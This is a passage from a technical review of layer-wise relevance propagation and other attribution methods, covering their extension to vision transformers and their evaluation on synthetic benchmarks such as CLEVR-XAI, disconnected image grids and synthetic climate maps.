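LRP-0's low score on VGG-16 may be partly due to the patch size. The relevance it assigns alternates in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancels when summed over a patch, so the ranking of patches is close to random. The closely related epsilon rule came out slightly ahead in the 2015 comparison, which used other networks, smaller squares and an epsilon of 0.01 or 100.

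The VGG-16 maps with the highest scores were also insensitive to the label. Gibaru and Nyiri computed maps for the network's top two labels on 50 more photographs and ranked each map's pixels by absolute relevance. The rank correlation between the two maps was 1.00 for every rule except LRP-0, where it was 0.76. They remark that ABPC gives high scores to maps that cover the object, which would explain why these maps still scored well.

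### Choosing a rule by its score

Because no theory determines the right rule for each layer, it is tempting to try many and keep the one with the best perturbation score. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, did this with the gamma rule, which has an adjustable preference for positive weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

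LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches the alpha-1-beta-0 rule as γ grows. They divided the layers of a VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ in each. They ran every combination with and without canonization, which merges certain layers without changing the network's output, for a total of 2 · 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. They scored each one for faithfulness, using AOPC with blurred regions, and for localisation, complexity, robustness and dependence on the label.

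Different settings scored best on different criteria, and these settings produced visibly different heatmaps of the same photograph. Canonization alone raised the AOPC of the alpha-1-beta-0 rule from 0.15 to 0.31 on DenseNet-121 and lowered that of an alpha-beta composite from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. It did not change the function that either network computed.

The search by Pahde and colleagues shows how much the settings matter, as they intended. But citing the winning configuration's AOPC as proof that its heatmaps are faithful would be circular, because the search selected that configuration for its high AOPC. Part of the problem is luck. If 2,592 equally good configurations had independent random errors in their scores, the best would score about 3.5 standard errors above the average. The errors are not independent when all configurations use the same pictures, so the real effect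 would be smaller. Testing the winner on new pictures removes this effect.

A rule chosen by blurring regions may be good at finding regions where a blur does damage, and testing it on new pictures would not remove that advantage. Checking it with a different replacement and region size is more informative. The comparison by Samek and colleagues avoided this problem because they had fixed LRP's settings beforehand. Gibaru and Nyiri defined their Hebbian weights by a formula rather than searching for them, but they also tried a second way of scaling the weights on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It raised the share of photographs that kept their label from 47% to 53%, a figure that needs confirmation on other photographs.

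The test's settings leave as much room for choice as LRP's. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows on several datasets that innocent-looking changes to the evaluation can change which method wins. It proposes ranking methods across many settings at once. This makes it harder to pick a favourable protocol, but it would not expose a map that is nearly the same for every label if such maps score well under all of the settings.

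## Vision transformers under competing propagation rules

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks. Vision transformers contain operations that the original propagation rules cannot handle, and researchers have extended LRP to these operations in several incompatible ways. These extensions can give different heatmaps for the same network and image, even when every map satisfies conservation.

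### From patches to a score

ViT-B/16, the model in many of these studies, cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds one token that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final decision. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step, in which the tokens exchange information, and a small conventional network that processes every token separately. Skip connections bypass both.

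Attention works as follows:

1. Compute a query, a key and a value for every token by multiplying it by three sets of learned weights.
2. Compare one token's query with every token's key. Each comparison gives a score xᵢ.
3. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ).
4. Average the values of all the tokens with these weights.

Write Q, K and V for the tables of queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a key. The attention weights A and the output O are then

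A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = A · V

Before each step, layer normalisation keeps a token's numbers on a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

### Why the original rules fail

The rules for ReLU layers divide relevance among inputs that the network multiplies by fixed weights. In the product A · V, the attention weights A and the values V both depend on the image. If the epsilon rule is applied once with the values as inputs and again with the attention weights as inputs, each set receives all the relevance, and the total doubles.

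When all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs.

Layer normalisation can make relevance disappear. For example, a simplified version only divides its inputs by their root mean square. For inputs of 1 and 7, this is 5, so the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. Gradient × input assigns the second output's relevance as −0.028 to the first input and 0.028 to the second, which add up to 0 instead of 1.4. The same happens with any function whose output stays constant when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number.

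The usual fix is to treat the divisor, 5, as a constant. The second number then receives the full 1.4 and the first receives nothing. This restores conservation but hides a real effect, since raising the first number would slightly lower the second output.

### Constant attention and AttnLRP

Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), a method from 2022, also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values and none reaches the queries and keys.

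Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules that also send relevance through the attention weights. For a product, each factor gets half. This matches the Shapley value with zero as the baseline, because the product is zero if either factor is missing. The relevance of the attention weight Aⱼᵢ is

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ · Vᵢₚ / (2 · Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

and the values receive the other half by the same formula, summed over j instead of p. For the softmax, the rule is

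R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

The remaining relevance goes to an implicit bias, which represents the output the softmax would produce anyway. For normalisation, AttnLRP still treats the divisor as constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged.

A small example shows what each treatment does. Suppose one token attends to two patches with scores of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 0 and 8, so the output is 0.75 · 0 + 0.25 · 8 = 2, which is also the relevance to distribute.

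| Treatment | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule for both factors, relevance copied through the softmax | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Constant attention weights | 0 | 2 | | | 2 |
| Half to each factor, relevance copied through the softmax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 0 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |

The third treatment conserves relevance but gives a relevance of 1 to a score of 0, and the rule one layer down must then divide by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues copied relevance through the softmax in a language model, values reached 10¹⁵ and the map looked like random noise. With constant attention or AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

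Treating attention as constant conserves total relevance exactly but misses the first patch's effect on the output. If the token could not attend to that patch, all its attention would go to the second one and the output would rise from 2 to 8. The first patch still gets zero relevance because its own value is zero. AttnLRP records the effect as −0.82, although only 0.18 of the original 2 reaches the values and scores. A copyright tag that mainly shifts attention towards or away from other patches could likewise show little or no relevance in a constant-attention map.

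### AttnLRP on ImageNet photographs

Achtibat and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet by region perturbation and reported the area between the two removal curves (ABPC). The margins of error were at most 0.04.

| Method | ABPC |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule in the linear layers | 2.53 |
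| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule in the linear layers | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule in the linear layers | 6.19 |

AttnLRP ranked first, but its new attention rules account for little of its lead. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, and switching from that version to AttnLRP added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gamma rule's effect to noisy gradients in vision transformers, and note that γ has to be tuned to the model and the data. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for image segments, needed 2,000 altered copies of each photograph.

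The attention rules made a bigger difference in language models. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP ranked a word from the correct answer highest in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

### Relevance that vanishes unnoticed

Many newer vision transformers progressively merge neighbouring patches, restrict attention to small windows, or replace the softmax. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to five such networks without adding rules for the new operations. Using 100 ImageNet images per network, they measured the sum of the pixel relevances as a fraction of the score, and the Pointing Game, which is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest pixel lies on the object.

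| Network | AttnLRP: Pointing Game | AttnLRP: sum | HiLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The relevance summed to zero on four networks and to three times the score on the fifth. Neither problem was visible in the maps, because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest pixel. The zeros arise when a normalisation layer runs without the rule that holds its divisor constant, as in the example with 1 and 7. A software quirk can cause this, so HiLRP includes a check that stops the program if it happens.

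HiLRP, the method that Nishankar and colleagues propose, sorts a network's operations into four kinds, each with one rule:

- Fixed linear maps, including the merging of patches, use the gamma rule.
- Products of two image-dependent factors treat one factor as constant.
- Normalisations and gates treat the divisor or gate as constant.
- Operations that only rearrange numbers copy the relevance along with them.

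If every step conserves relevance, so does any chain of steps. In practice, the relevance summed over the pixels was between 13% and 77% of the score, because bias parameters and the gamma rule in the early layers cause deviations from exact conservation. Nishankar and colleagues therefore claim exact conservation only for the tokens.

The Pointing Game gives weak support for HiLRP's maps. The team found that a fixed bright blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every image, does very well in this test because ImageNet objects are large and central. On 50 images, the team also compared the maps with Shapley values estimated over image segments. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.417, compared with 0.321 for the best gradient method and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, HiLRP and Grad-CAM scored about the same, at 0.528 and 0.515. The comparison did not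 include the AttnLRP maps that had failed conservation, so it does not show that restoring conservation made the maps more faithful.

On the ordinary ViT-B, AttnLRP's softmax rule conserved only 0.29 of the relevance, while constant attention conserved 0.82. But the softmax rule located objects better, and AttnLRP also had a slightly higher ABPC in the 2024 experiment. Nishankar and colleagues chose constant attention because it conserves more relevance, and accepted weaker localisation.

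### Rules for single operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) took the division into simple operations further. Its program, DynamicLRP, follows the record that deep-learning software keeps of every calculation and applies a rule to each entry. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for images, text and sound, without model-specific code.

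On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had an ABPC of 1.46 over 1,000 images, far above integrated gradients at 0.10. (Scores from different papers are not on the same scale.) The tie is weak evidence that either method is right, because Lee and Millan Arias had tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. But they left out the softmax and sent relevance through the values only, so the result again suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule hardly affects this test on image models. On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an established LRP program scored 1.69. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which network was tested on which of its two datasets, ImageNette and CIFAR-10.

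For additions, such as those at skip connections, Lee and Millan Arias describe splitting relevance by the absolute size of the two terms. Bach and colleagues had used this same division as their example of a map that conserves relevance but is meaningless.

### Splitting relevance at the skip connections

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, concentrate on how much relevance should bypass each block. Their method, GradSkip, works with whole patches and passes relevance down by

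Rˡ⁻¹ = β_main · Wᵀ · Rˡ + β_skip · Rˡ, with β_main + β_skip = 1

The table W combines the attention weights with the sizes of gradients and tokens. It gives more weight to attention heads (parallel attention steps within a block) that have strong gradients and concentrate on few patches. The two β values depend on how much the block's output and its input each appear to affect the score. Each row of W sums to 1, so the total relevance stays constant, and a final rescaling at each layer enforces this.

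Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base. They measured how the output changed as they inserted or deleted pixels in order of relevance, with three kinds of replacement:

| Method | Insertion–deletion score (higher is better) | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.44–0.45 | 0.868 |
| MUTEX, a masking method | 0.40–0.43 | 0.861 |
| AttnLRP | 0.26–0.30 | 0.484 |
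| Constant attention and normalisation | 0.25–0.28 | 0.582 |

GradSkip also had the best insertion–deletion scores on a second transformer, DeiT-Base, and on images of blood cells. On the blood cells with DeiT-Base, however, it led MUTEX by at most 0.01, and the two tied with one kind of replacement. GradSkip needed about a fourteenth of MUTEX's computation.

GradSkip's relevance values always add up to 1, whatever the network's score. Every quantity in the calculation is non-negative, so the map cannot show evidence against the label. Each step also uses a non-negative matrix whose columns add up to 1, the same structure that made alpha-1-beta-0 maps converge and become insensitive to the label. GradSkip may avoid this insensitivity because the gradients in W change with the label, but confirming that would require comparing maps for different labels.

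### A range of maps from one game

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the alpha-beta rule as a game in which two players trace paths from the output back to the pixels. At each neuron, the current player picks an input at random, with probabilities that depend on the inputs' contributions. If the chosen input has a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. A pixel's relevance is the score times the difference between the weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn and the weight of those that reach it on the opponent's.

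The temperature τ controls how strongly the players favour large contributions. The probability of choosing an input is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. For contributions of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 when τ = 1, which is the ordinary alpha-beta rule, and 0.9 and 0.1 when τ = 0.5. Because the shares add up to 1 in both cases, changing the temperature changes the map without breaking conservation, apart from what the bias parameters and the stabilising constant absorb. Attention weights and normalisation statistics are treated as constants, as in CP-LRP.

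The researchers chose settings on 50 validation images and tested them on 565 others, again with ViT-B/16. Localisation here is the share of relevance inside the object's outline. To measure faithfulness, they deleted pixels and calculated the area under the score curve over the first 20% of deletions; lower values are better.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
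| Game, settings chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| Game with τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |

The map that located the object best was less faithful than AttnLRP. When the researchers chose the game's settings for faithfulness instead, the map's faithfulness score improved to 6.78 but remained behind AttnLRP's. Its lead in localisation held on PASCAL VOC photographs without new tuning, where it scored 0.459 against 0.413 for the best rival.

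These papers also report different Pointing Game scores for AttnLRP on a ViT-B model. Buratti and colleagues report 0.484, Nishankar and colleagues report 0.78, and *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.855. The experiments used different images and settings, and all three papers introduce a competing method, so a ranking from any one of them is little reason to prefer a propagation rule.

### Why conservation is not enough

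Conservation fixes only the sum of a heatmap, not how relevance is distributed over its thousands of pixels. Multiplying by a constant can make any map with a nonzero sum satisfy conservation, even a map of random numbers. LRP's requirement is stricter because it applies at every layer, but it still leaves open how relevance is divided at each neuron. Nishankar and colleagues found that conservation held on Swin and PVT-v2 for every value of γ, while the appearance of the map changed. They concede that the final heatmap depends on a choice that the theory does not determine.

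A conserving map can even be identical for two networks that use a pixel in opposite ways. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, compare two small networks with the output f = h₁ + h₂ and the same first hidden neuron, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The second neuron differs:

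First network: h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)

Second network: h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + 6x₂)

When both pixels are 1, every hidden neuron equals 1 and both networks output 2. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives each pixel a relevance of 1 in both networks. But near this input, the first network's output equals x₁ + x₂ and the second's equals −3x₁ + 5x₂. Setting x₁ to zero in the second network raises the output from 2 to 6, although the map assigns that pixel half of the score. LRP-0 produces different maps for the two networks, (1, 1) and (−3, 5), which also sum to 2.

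Failing conservation does not prove that a map is unfaithful either. In the normalisation example, the values −0.028 and 0.028 sum to zero but correctly describe small changes to the inputs. In the attention example, only the treatment that lost most of the relevance showed the first patch's influence.

Conservation is still useful for finding mistakes in the calculation. If the relevance sums to zero or to three times the score, an engineer can tell that a layer lacks its rule, an error the Pointing Game did not reveal. Conservation also means that a pixel's relevance is a share of the score.

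### Planted evidence is missing from these tests

None of the image results above comes from a test in which the researchers planted the evidence and knew that the network used it.

| Method | Evidence from images |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Removing regions |
| HiLRP | Object outlines; Shapley values estimated over segments |
| DynamicLRP | Removing patches or pixels |
| GradSkip | Inserting and deleting pixels; object boxes and outlines |
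| Game-theoretic rules | Deleting pixels; object outlines; randomised weights |

Object outlines show where the object is, which may not be what the network relied on. The question-answering tests of AttnLRP and DynamicLRP come closer to identifying what the network relied on, because the position of the answer in the text is known. But Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also use other words, so a map that highlights those words is not necessarily wrong. Image datasets with known evidence exist, but Nishankar and colleagues note that researchers have used them mainly to test explanations of convolutional networks.

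## Synthetic tests where the correct map is known

Researchers who generate their own images can decide which pixels determine the answer and then compare a heatmap with a known correct map, without altering the image or the network. In CLEVR-XAI, a test with computer-generated scenes, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule produced the best maps. On synthetic climate maps, the same rule did worse than LRP-0. Much of this disagreement arises because CLEVR-XAI checks whether relevance falls on the right object, while the climate test also checks its sign and amount at every point.

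### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR is a collection of rendered scenes and questions that researchers use to test visual reasoning. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects are spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the network chooses among 28 possible answers.

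For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes and a mask for every object. To obtain the masks, they rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object. They then generated two sets of questions:

- The 39,761 simple questions each ask about a property of one object, and the ground-truth mask contains that object's pixels.
- The 100,000 complex questions also involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, so several objects may matter.

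Complex questions have no single correct mask. If a question asks how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the cube matters, and the objects to its left may matter too. The team therefore made several masks for each complex question. The narrowest contains only the objects that the network must identify uniquely to answer the question, such as the grey cube.

The network they tested has four convolutional layers that turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. A separate part turns the question into a list of numbers. The network combines every pair of cells with the question, passes each combination through four fully connected layers, adds up the results and computes the answer in three more layers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Its accuracy on counting questions was lower, at 72.2% to 93.0% depending on the type, so the team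 left those questions out when comparing heatmaps.

They also left out wrong answers, because a faithful map for a wrong answer can miss the masked object. In one example, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". None of the methods put any relevance on the ball. The network had apparently picked out a small brown cylinder instead.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

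Arras and colleagues score a heatmap in two ways. With K for the number of pixels in the mask, the scores are

mass accuracy = (relevance inside the mask) / (relevance in the whole image)

rank accuracy = (number of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask) / K

Suppose an image has six pixels. The mask covers two, with relevance values of 6 and 1, and the other four have values of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mass accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The two most relevant pixels have values of 6 and 2, and only the first is inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5.

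A map with a single bright pixel on the target gets a perfect mass accuracy of 1, because the measure does not require relevance to cover the whole object. This is sensible, since a network may need only part of an object to recognise its material.

A colour image has three relevance values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the team tried ten ways of combining them into one. For LRP, summing the squares of the three values gave the highest mass accuracy. Squaring removes the signs, so evidence against the answer counts the same as evidence for it. It also gives the pixels with the largest values a greater share of the total. In the six-pixel example, squaring every value raises the mass accuracy from 0.7 to 37/41.5 = 0.89, although the ranking of the pixels stays the same. A mass accuracy of 0.85 on this benchmark therefore does not mean that 85% of the original relevance fell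 on the target.

### The scores and the tuning behind them

| Method | Simple questions: mass, target | Simple questions: rank, target | Simple questions: mass, all objects | Complex questions: mass, narrowest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
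| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The best version of LRP used the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the hidden layers and, in the first layer, the box rule, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. The average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.03.

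The scores for all objects are less impressive than they look. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that benchmark scores may be too high when the ground-truth structures stand out visually, and every object in these scenes stands out from the grey surface. A method that brightened anything conspicuous would therefore score well on all objects, but not on single targets, because the average scene contains five or six other objects that are just as conspicuous. LRP's maps clearly depend on the question, since they put 85% of their squared relevance on the target, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background.

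The team tuned every method on the benchmark itself. They tried several versions of each method and all ten ways of combining the colour values, then reported the best score on the same simple questions. They acknowledge that users normally have no masks to tune with, and that an ideal method would need no tuning. These settings strongly affect the scores. Integrated gradients, which needs a reference image, had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with a uniform image in the average colour but only 0.27 with a black one, the usual choice.

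LRP's scores also depended on which rules it used. A composite with the epsilon rule in the last three layers matched the best version or did slightly worse. Using the epsilon rule in all the fully connected layers consistently lowered the scores, and using it in every layer "performed very poorly". The score of 0.85 therefore applies only to one set of rules.

With so many questions, luck is unlikely to explain the ranking. A more likely explanation is that the chosen settings suit this network and these scenes. The team partially checked this by using the settings from the simple questions on the complex ones. LRP kept its lead, but the network and the images were the same.

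### Whether the network has to use the masked object

The benchmark is based on the assumption that the network uses the target object to answer the question. For colour questions, it almost has to, because an object's colour appears only on the object. Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison with colour questions alone. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, versus 0.85 for all simple questions, and the scores of the other leading methods also changed little. They concluded that the network focuses on the target regardless of the question.

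For colour questions, the argument doesn't depend on heatmaps, because a network that names the right colour must be using pixels of the target. The evidence is weaker for shape, size and material, because it comes from the scores of the same heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to judge. The team mentions that the network could recognise an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. They expect this to be uncommon because objects often overlap, which makes their surroundings unreliable.

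Even for colour questions, relevance outside the mask is not necessarily an error. To answer a question about "the tiny cyan sphere", the network has to distinguish that sphere from the other objects, so those objects may influence the result. Arras and colleagues accept that a score of 1 may be unattainable, because the network sometimes seems uncertain between objects. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90.

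### Grids with disconnected cells

A different kind of test guarantees that some pixels have no influence. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and explained the label of one of them. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the correct cell, so a uniform map gets 0.25.

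If an ordinary network processes the whole grid, relevance in another cell may be faithful, because two dogs of different breeds look similar and the features of one can raise the score for the other. The researchers therefore built a version called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final layers, with zero weights from all other cells. The other three photographs cannot affect the score, so any relevance on them is an error of the method. To make the test harder, two opposite corners contain photographs with the same label.

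The team computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Their main LRP setup used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers and the box rule in the first layer. This setup and the gradient methods were nearly perfect on the disconnected grids. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs with the same label, although only one could have influenced the score.

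LRP passes this test almost automatically, because the rules in this setup send no relevance through zero-weight connections. Rao and colleagues describe the test as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass. It does not check whether LRP puts relevance in the right place within the correct cell.

The propagation rule made more difference on the ordinary grids. When the convolutional layers used the gamma rule with γ between 0 (equivalent to the epsilon rule) and 0.01, LRP located the correct cell poorly, especially in maps that went all the way down to the pixels. It did well with γ at 0.1 and 0.25, and also with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

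They attribute this to the signs of the relevance values. The epsilon rule separates positive and negative relevance well in the last layers, and a rule that favours positive contributions then passes these signs down almost unchanged. The resulting maps score highly but omit the negative contributions in the layers below. Unlike an ordinary ResNet-50, the networks also score each grid position separately before averaging, so relevance can differ between cells.

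### An equivalent network with a different map

Rao and colleagues also made the alpha-1-beta-0 rule fail on the disconnected grids by inserting an extra layer before the final layers of VGG-19. One new neuron sums all the activity from the disconnected cells, and another computes the negative of that sum. The next layer receives both with equal weights, so they cancel exactly and the network's output stays the same for every image.

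Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives 2 from the correct cell, 98 from the first added neuron and −98 from the second. The sum is still 2. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule counts only the positive contributions, so it sends 98% of the relevance to the disconnected cells and 2% to the correct one:

98 / (2 + 98) = 0.98

In the experiment, too, nearly all the relevance moved to cells that could not affect the output. LRP-0 avoids this error. It sends 49 times the neuron's relevance through one added neuron and −49 times through the other, and these amounts cancel again when they reach the same pixels.

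Such a layer has no practical use, but trained networks contain partial cancellations like the one in the two-pixel network at the start. A map from this rule depends on how the neurons are arranged, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different maps.

### Sea temperatures with known contributions

Neither CLEVR-XAI nor the grids show how much relevance a pixel should have. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made this measurable by generating their data from a known formula. Each input is a world map of sea surface temperatures at 458 grid points, given as deviations from the seasonal average. The researchers drew a million such maps at random, with the correlations between places that appear in real observations. The output stands for the climate of some region:

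F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈), with Cᵢ(0) = 0

Each function Cᵢ consists of straight segments that meet at five break points, so the output is nonlinear in the temperatures. Because the output is a sum with one term Cᵢ(xᵢ) per grid point, the true contribution of point i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), which is positive in some places and negative in others.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps. The network explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for linear regression. They then correlated each heatmap with the true contributions. The average correlation was about 0.8 for LRP-0, about the same as for integrated gradients and for setting single points to zero. The plain gradient had almost no correlation with the true contributions, because it measures how sensitive the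 output is to each input, not how much each input contributes.

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule did worse. In one map that the team examined closely, its correlation was 0.58, against 0.82 for LRP-0. The 0.58 is generous, because the team compared the rule with the absolute sizes of the true contributions so that wrong signs would not lower its score. In this example, the rule marked the Atlantic as having raised the output when it had actually lowered it.

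One reason is that the rule can give a point only the sign of the output or zero. This does not explain why points that lowered the output receive relevance at all. A network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, shows how it happens:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁) = 2

f = h₁ − h₂ = 2

For positive inputs, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₁ = x₂ − x₁, so the true contributions of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 are −1 and 3. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives all the relevance to h₁, which passes a quarter of it to x₁. The negative effect of x₁ goes through h₂, which receives no relevance.

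| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 if one neuron computes x₂ − x₁ directly | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row matches another observation by Mamalakis and colleagues, who found that the rule highlighted only the points with positive contributions when they explained a linear model. Signs become mixed when hidden layers split an input's effect into parts that go through different neurons. The amounts are wrong in both cases. The scores must still add up to the correct total, so omitting negative contributions reduces the positive ones by the same amount.

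LRP-0 can also get the size of a contribution wrong. Suppose a function Cᵢ has a slope of 1 up to a break point at 1 and a slope of 3 above it. At xᵢ = 2, the true contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. In a ReLU network that has learned this function exactly, LRP-0 multiplies the current slope by the input and gets 3 · 2 = 6. This is 2 too high because the product omits the effect of the bias parameter that creates the break point.

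Some of the gap between 0.8 and a perfect correlation may come from the network itself. The formula gives the true contributions in the data, and the researchers have to assume that the network learned the same ones. Since neighbouring temperatures are correlated, a network could shift some of a point's contribution to its neighbour and still predict well. The linear regression shows how large such an effect can be. Its gradient × input maps had a correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth, and the whole shortfall came from the model, because gradient × input explains a linear model exactly, apart from its constant.

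### The right place with the wrong sign

The climate network was fully connected and the CLEVR network had convolutional layers, which might explain why the alpha-1-beta-0 rule gave different results. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested a convolutional network on a task where it is known which pixels count for or against an answer. The network classifies black-and-white images of circular and square frames by which shape covers more pixels. Pixels in square frames are therefore evidence for the answer "squares", and pixels in circular frames are evidence against it. The network was more than 99% accurate.

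| Rule | Correlation with the correct map in the examples |
|---|---|
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP-0 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Composite: LRP-0 in fully connected layers, alpha-1-beta-0 in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | About 0.7 |

In one image, two square frames covered 270 pixels and a circular frame covered 180. The alpha-1-beta-0 map highlighted all three frames and nothing else, so its mass accuracy would have been perfect with a mask of all the frames. But it marked the circle as evidence for "squares". When the researchers explained a label with a negative score, the map marked every frame as evidence against that label.

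This largely explains why the tests disagree. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule also does badly on a convolutional network when the sign of the relevance matters. LRP-0 gets the signs mostly right, but its maps are noisy, and on a deeper convolutional network for weather maps they were too noisy to interpret. The composite uses LRP-0 near the output to assign the signs, then uses the alpha-1-beta-0 rule to carry them down to the pixels without adding much noise. Rao and colleagues gave the same explanation for the good results on their grids.

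The network probably uses the frames, since nothing else in the images carries information, but it may not use every pixel of a frame equally. It might recognise squares mainly by their corners, and a faithful map would then be brighter there than the correct map is.

Even the location of the relevance can depend on how the image is encoded. The frame pixels had a value of 1 and the background pixels 0. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the network's output for each picture did not change. The frame pixels were now 0, so most LRP rules gave them no relevance, as they do with the black background of a handwritten digit. These rules highlighted the pixels around the frame's edges instead. Only the composite with the flat rule, which ignores pixel values, gave nearly the same map as before. A dark region in a heatmap may therefore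 contain evidence whose pixel value is zero.

### Why the alpha-1-beta-0 rule can succeed on CLEVR-XAI

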